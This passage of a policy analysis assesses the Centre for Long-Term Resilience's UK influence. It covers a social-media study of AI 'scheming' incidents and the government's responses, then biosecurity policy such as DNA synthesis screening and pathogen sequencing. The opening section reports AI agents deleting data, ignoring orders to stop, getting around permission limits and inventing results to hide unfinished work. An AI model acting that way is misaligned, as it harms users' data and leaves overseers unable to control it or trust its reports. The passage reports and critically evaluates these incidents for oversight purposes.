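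They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer doesn't share. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only contrary to what people wanted. Their figures can therefore include an AI agent that openly ignored an instruction without deceiving anyone.

The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from X, dated between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI alongside words suggesting deception or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, then discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420.

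A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and scored each from 0 to 9 on the strength of its evidence. To score 5, a post had to include a transcript or screenshot that was better explained by scheming-related behaviour than by an ordinary error. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more. The researchers then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Typical cases involved AI agents that deleted data, ignored orders to stop, got around limits on their permissions or invented results to hide unfinished work. Most of the harm was minor or reversible. The researchers found no catastrophic case, and for the more serious losses they couldn't rule out simple incompetence. Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored 5, which means the evidence was incomplete, the behaviour was minor or there was some doubt about credibility. One scored 8 and none scored 9.

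The exact totals make the scoring look more certain than it is. Two experts scored 52 posts to test it, and Claude's scores agreed with their joint judgement slightly better than the experts had agreed with each other. But fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts passed. If Claude had wrongly passed one in 400, about half of the 895 posts that passed would be mistakes, and a test on 52 posts could easily miss an error that rare.

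Such mistakes would distort the total more than the trend. Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and general complaints about AI rose 1.3-fold. If false alarms were a steady share of the screened posts, they would also have risen only 1.7-fold. More talk about AI therefore can't explain the whole rise.

Even so, the figures can't show how often AI systems scheme. That would require knowing how many times people used an AI system that could have schemed, and only the companies have that information. If people gave AI agents five times as much work and the agents misbehaved at the same rate, incidents would rise fivefold. Several new models and tools for running agents came out during those five months, so use probably grew.

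People may also have become more or less willing to post. X has many technology workers and AI enthusiasts, who may be quick to share a strange screenshot, while professionals often can't publish transcripts from work. Some users won't notice anything is wrong, and a few screenshots may be fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number is almost certainly higher than their count, but they accept that outsiders can't tell by how much.

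They compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators use these reports to decide what to investigate, not to measure how common a side effect is. The study works well as a guide to what to investigate, but it is weaker evidence that AI models are becoming more deceptive.

CLTR also has an interest in the result, because the study recommends more investment in the kind of monitoring CLTR had just built. It helps that the researchers published their scoring rules and were frank about the method's limits.

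### The position in late 2026

The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious loss of control incidents, and on governments to take emergency powers to restrict AI services temporarily. On 12 October 2026, six weeks after that article, the British government announced measures that partly match these requests.

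The Cabinet Office said it would examine how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It would also explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI that evades human oversight. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which the government thinks could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies it usually plans for. Three months earlier, the National Risk Register had classed AI as a slow-moving, chronic risk, which is hard to reconcile with that view.

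These are mostly promises to study a problem. The government still has to settle the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. Reporting rules for hospitals and power companies would also not cover many of the incidents in CLTR's study, which often involved individual users and software developers.

CLTR has a better claim to influence here than on most of its 2021 proposals. It had been asking for incident reporting since 2024, and a government institute had funded its research on loss of control. But the announcement also followed security incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and Narayan referred to recent warnings from AI companies and their employees. Those incidents and warnings could have prompted the same measures without CLTR.

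Britain still appears to have no bill specifically for the developers of the most powerful AI. The government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek suitable legislation for them. In October 2026 Narayan promised only to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the AI Security Institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors, and argued that laws achieve little without expert institutions to enforce them. The comparison also supports CLTR's case for legislation, because those inspectors had a legal right to enter factories, while the institute has relied on AI companies to cooperate.

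Several of CLTR's requests remain unmet. AI companies in Britain have no general duty to report loss of control incidents, and ministers have not taken up the proposed powers to demand information and restrict access to models in an emergency. The government has also left requests from the 2021 list unmet. It has not ruled out using AI anywhere in the nuclear command system, adopted a working definition of autonomous weapons or, as far as is publicly known, set up a defence software regulator.

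## What did the centre ask for on biological threats, and what did the government do?

In the biosecurity chapter of *Future Proof*, Ord and colleagues warn that the government planned for influenza before Covid-19 and could make the same kind of mistake again by preparing only for another natural pandemic. A laboratory accident or a deliberate attack might be worse, and they think human-caused pandemics are the greater worry for this century. Yet the government's Integrated Review of March 2021 barely mentioned them and put far more emphasis on nuclear weapons. As far as anyone knows, nobody has ever caused a pandemic on purpose, so ranking human-caused pandemics above natural ones depends on a judgement about where biotechnology is heading.

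The chapter had three contributors. Cassidy Nelson and Gregory Lewis jointly led biosecurity research at the Future of Humanity Institute. Piers Millett told a UK Parliament hearing on engineering biology that he had spent much of his career working on the Biological Weapons Convention at the United Nations.

Three of the centre's four biosecurity proposals have a price, totalling £2 million a year plus a one-off £3 million. Biosecurity would therefore have received less than 4% of the programme's annual budget, even though the centre rated it the most neglected of its four subjects.

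### One body for every biological threat

The first proposal was a National Centre for Biosecurity, costing £1 million a year, to prevent and prepare for every kind of large biological threat. It would counter biological weapons, develop defences, promote responsible biotechnology and build expertise. The next major pandemic might be decades away, so Ord and colleagues wanted a permanent body that would outlast ministers' interest. They were also content for the new UK Health Security Agency to do this job.

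Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had already recommended a national biosecurity centre in December 2020. Ministers did not accept the idea, but said in March 2021 that they were urgently working out who should be responsible for biosecurity in the long term.

The UK Government promised formal central leadership in its *UK Biological Security Strategy* of June 2023. By July 2025 it had appointed a lead minister and set up a coordinating unit in the Cabinet Office, according to its *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025). The plan also included a senior official to oversee the strategy until 2030, the American trade publication HSToday reported.

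This meets much of the 2021 request, though responsibility is still divided. Nine government bodies share the strategy's 15 intended outcomes, and their senior officials meet quarterly to review progress. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, called the strategy world-leading but thought the UK had not yet built a response equal to the threat.

The government has since announced more than £1.83 billion for a Network of National Biosecurity Centres. These are large laboratories, unlike the small policy body with a similar name that *Future Proof* proposed.

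Planning has also moved beyond influenza. In Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise with thousands of participants, officials responded to an invented enterovirus, which belongs to a different family from both influenza and coronaviruses. They are now preparing plans for all five main routes of transmission, according to the UK Government's latest progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). The government links much of this work to the Covid-19 Inquiry, so the work is weak evidence of CLTR's influence.

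### Finding an unknown pathogen

Most hospital tests look for particular pathogens, so a patient with a new disease may test negative for everything. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample. Software then compares it with a database of known pathogens and reports the closest matches. A new pathogen won't match exactly, but will usually have relatives in the database. Ord and colleagues explain that with Covid-19, the closest match would have been SARS, with enough differences to show that the virus was new.

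Finding an outbreak early matters because infections grow exponentially. If they double twice a week, an outbreak found three weeks sooner is 64 times smaller, and health workers may still be able to trace every contact.

*Future Proof* proposed a £3 million prize for the first group to build software that turned raw sequencing data into results a doctor could use. It put the cost of sequencing at about £100 a sample. It also claimed that prizes are around ten times as cost-effective as ordinary research projects, partly because competitors overestimate their chances of winning. Some of that saving comes from shifting costs to the losing teams, whose work the government doesn't pay for.

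The government appears not to have offered the prize. Instead, it supported a working service that began with pilots in intensive care units, led by Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust in London. In 2025 the government planned to expand the service from 10 NHS trusts to as many as 30, and a year later the network had reached 18 sites. A diagnosis takes seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests.

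Coverage is still thin. A national platform that collects the results received about 900 samples between October 2025 and March 2026, roughly five a day for the whole country. The service also concentrates on people with severe respiratory illness, and a virus may spread for weeks before it makes someone that ill. The network could well give an earlier warning than Britain had in 2020, but it would catch the first few cases only by luck.

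Sewage monitoring can detect infections in people who never go to hospital. A new British system covers 31 sites and tests for 12 priority pathogens, but it would miss an unknown one. The government is also developing metagenomic methods for wastewater.

The government's wording on metagenomics is also a rare piece of textual evidence for CLTR's influence. In *Future Proof* in 2021, Ord and colleagues wrote that the technique could identify "new, unexpected pathogens in the first few infected patients, rather than months later". Four years later, the minister Pat McFadden used the same sentence with trivial changes in his foreword to the UK Government report. Whoever drafted the foreword had probably seen *Future Proof* or something that borrowed from it. But the hospital pilots had already started by then, so the shared wording can't show that CLTR prompted them.

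### The leadership council

Biotechnology is often "dual use", meaning the same advance can help someone make a medicine or a weapon. The third proposal was therefore a Biosecurity Leadership Council, where government, universities and companies would develop policy together. A liaison officer, a job that already existed in the United States, would build links between scientists, the police and the intelligence agencies. The council and officer would together cost £1 million a year.

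In 2023 the government created a Biological Security Leadership Council, later renamed the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, which has brought together experts from industry, universities and think tanks every quarter. CLTR was a member by early 2026. The panel's original name was nearly identical to that of the council proposed in *Future Proof*, but both names may come from the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, on which Ord and colleagues modelled their proposal.

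The new name reflects a different purpose. The science department set up the panel to develop "pro-innovation" ways to manage risk, while the 2021 plan put equal weight on contact with the security services. Neither government progress report mentions a liaison officer.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies for work on vaccines, medicines and crops. A company that screens its orders checks whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. If something looks wrong, staff can review the order before the company decides whether to fill it. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, illustrates the danger with a 2018 paper describing how researchers recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA.

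Many DNA suppliers already screen voluntarily. Ord and colleagues wanted every supplier to follow stricter guidelines than the main industry protocol, with the same rules for imported DNA and controls on the machines that make it. They were less clear about whether they wanted the guidelines to be compulsory, because they wrote that companies should be "required" to follow them but also that Britain should press for regulation if self-regulation left gaps. They gave no cost for this proposal, unlike their other biosecurity proposals.

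CLTR turned the idea into a detailed plan two years later. *Report launch*, by Nelson and Rose, summarises a workshop that CLTR held for the science department in October 2023. Sophie Rose, whom CLTR later appointed to lead its biosecurity policy, is a different person from Sophie Dannreuther.

Nelson and Rose set out four stages. The government would first publish guidance, then provide shared databases for screening and for reporting suspicious orders. Next, it would use performance standards and red teams to find out which methods work best. Finally, it would make screening a legal duty, with financial incentives to help companies comply. The order is sensible, because a law passed too early could force suppliers to buy tools that nobody had properly tested.

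The government completed the first stage in October 2024 by publishing its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The guidance applies to everyone who makes or buys synthetic DNA and RNA in the UK, but it is voluntary. Ministers said Britain was the second country to publish such guidance.

Screening was still not required by law in mid-2026. In its July report, the UK Government promised to decide over the next twelve months whether to make the guidance legally binding. In August, ministers in Andy Burnham's new government were considering changing existing laws to make suppliers verify their customers and report suspicious orders, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). No bill appears to have followed by early December. The government announced no domestic controls on the machines in either progress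 report.

CLTR may well have helped shape the guidance, since it had advised the responsible department on this subject a year earlier. The advisory panel recommended publishing the guidance, though CLTR may have joined the panel only afterwards. The best outside confirmation of CLTR's access is a written answer by Lord Vallance, the minister who chaired the panel, in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). He said that the department regularly engaged CLTR and had invited it to present a cost-benefit analysis of screening in January 2026. A parliamentarian had asked for the government's assessment of that analysis, but Vallance didn't give one.

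The government also had other reasons to act. Four months before CLTR's workshop, the 2023 strategy had committed it to preventing the misuse of engineering biology. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United States, the European Union and New Zealand. By 2026, AI companies were also warning that their models might help people make biological weapons.

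### Objections to a legal duty

The main objection from industry is cost. Checking a sequence with software is cheap, but paying people to review doubtful orders is more expensive. As the price of DNA falls, screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs, and a company that screens can lose business to one that doesn't. A legal duty to screen would remove the advantage of companies that don't by making every supplier pay.

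*Competitive Compliance*, a 2026 paper by Franz, Hovde and Weathers for the American Enterprise Institute, cites a UK analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. This is probably the study CLTR published in December 2025. The study fills a gap in *Future Proof*, but screening would cost more than it saved if the true benefit were less than about two sevenths of the estimate. An error of that size is easy to make when the benefit depends on the chance of an attack that has never happened.

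Another worry is regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to burden smaller rivals. Franz and colleagues are largely unpersuaded by this because many suppliers compete in the market, free screening tools exist, and regulators could adapt the standards to different kinds of business.

Screening could also delay useful research, especially work on vaccines for dangerous diseases, where scientists have good reasons to order sequences that are flagged. Suppliers can approve these orders once they have verified the customer, but a slow check could still hold up an experiment, and small or new laboratories might find it harder to prove that they are legitimate. The shared databases that Nelson and Rose proposed would reduce the burden on suppliers, though researchers would still have to answer questions.

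A lighter option is to make screening a condition of public research grants. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compares this approach with voluntary guidance and compulsory regulation. The United States has adopted such a policy, but it covers only federally funded science, as NTI points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. A British grant condition would likewise miss research without public funding. Even a full legal duty would have limited effect without cooperation from other countries that make DNA, which is why *Future Proof* recommended both import rules and international regulation.

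### AI-enabled biology and mirror life

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's later biosecurity work has increasingly dealt with AI. The centre lists an October 2023 paper on AI and biological weapons and a March 2024 paper on specialised AI tools for biology. It recommended risk assessments over evaluations for these tools. An evaluation tests what a tool can do, while a risk assessment can also consider who might use it and what else they would need to cause harm.

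The government has put more effort into testing. The AI Security Institute has a permanent team that examines how advanced AI could assist chemical or biological misuse. In July 2026 the government also said it would look at options for legislation on AI-enabled biological risks.

The government's largest recent commitment on biological threats is to defence. In October 2026 it announced an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mainly as computing power, credits for using their models and technical support. The lab will therefore depend heavily on companies whose products may add to the risk it is meant to reduce. CLTR is not among the partners the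 Cabinet Office names in the announcement.

Mirror life is a more distant concern. Many of the molecules in living things exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. A mirror organism, which nobody has built, would use the opposite forms. Scientists worry that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to digest them, so the bacteria could spread largely unchecked. The government treats mirror biology as a medium- to long-term risk and wants international agreement on how to handle research that might lead to it. There is little public record of any advice from CLTR on the subject.
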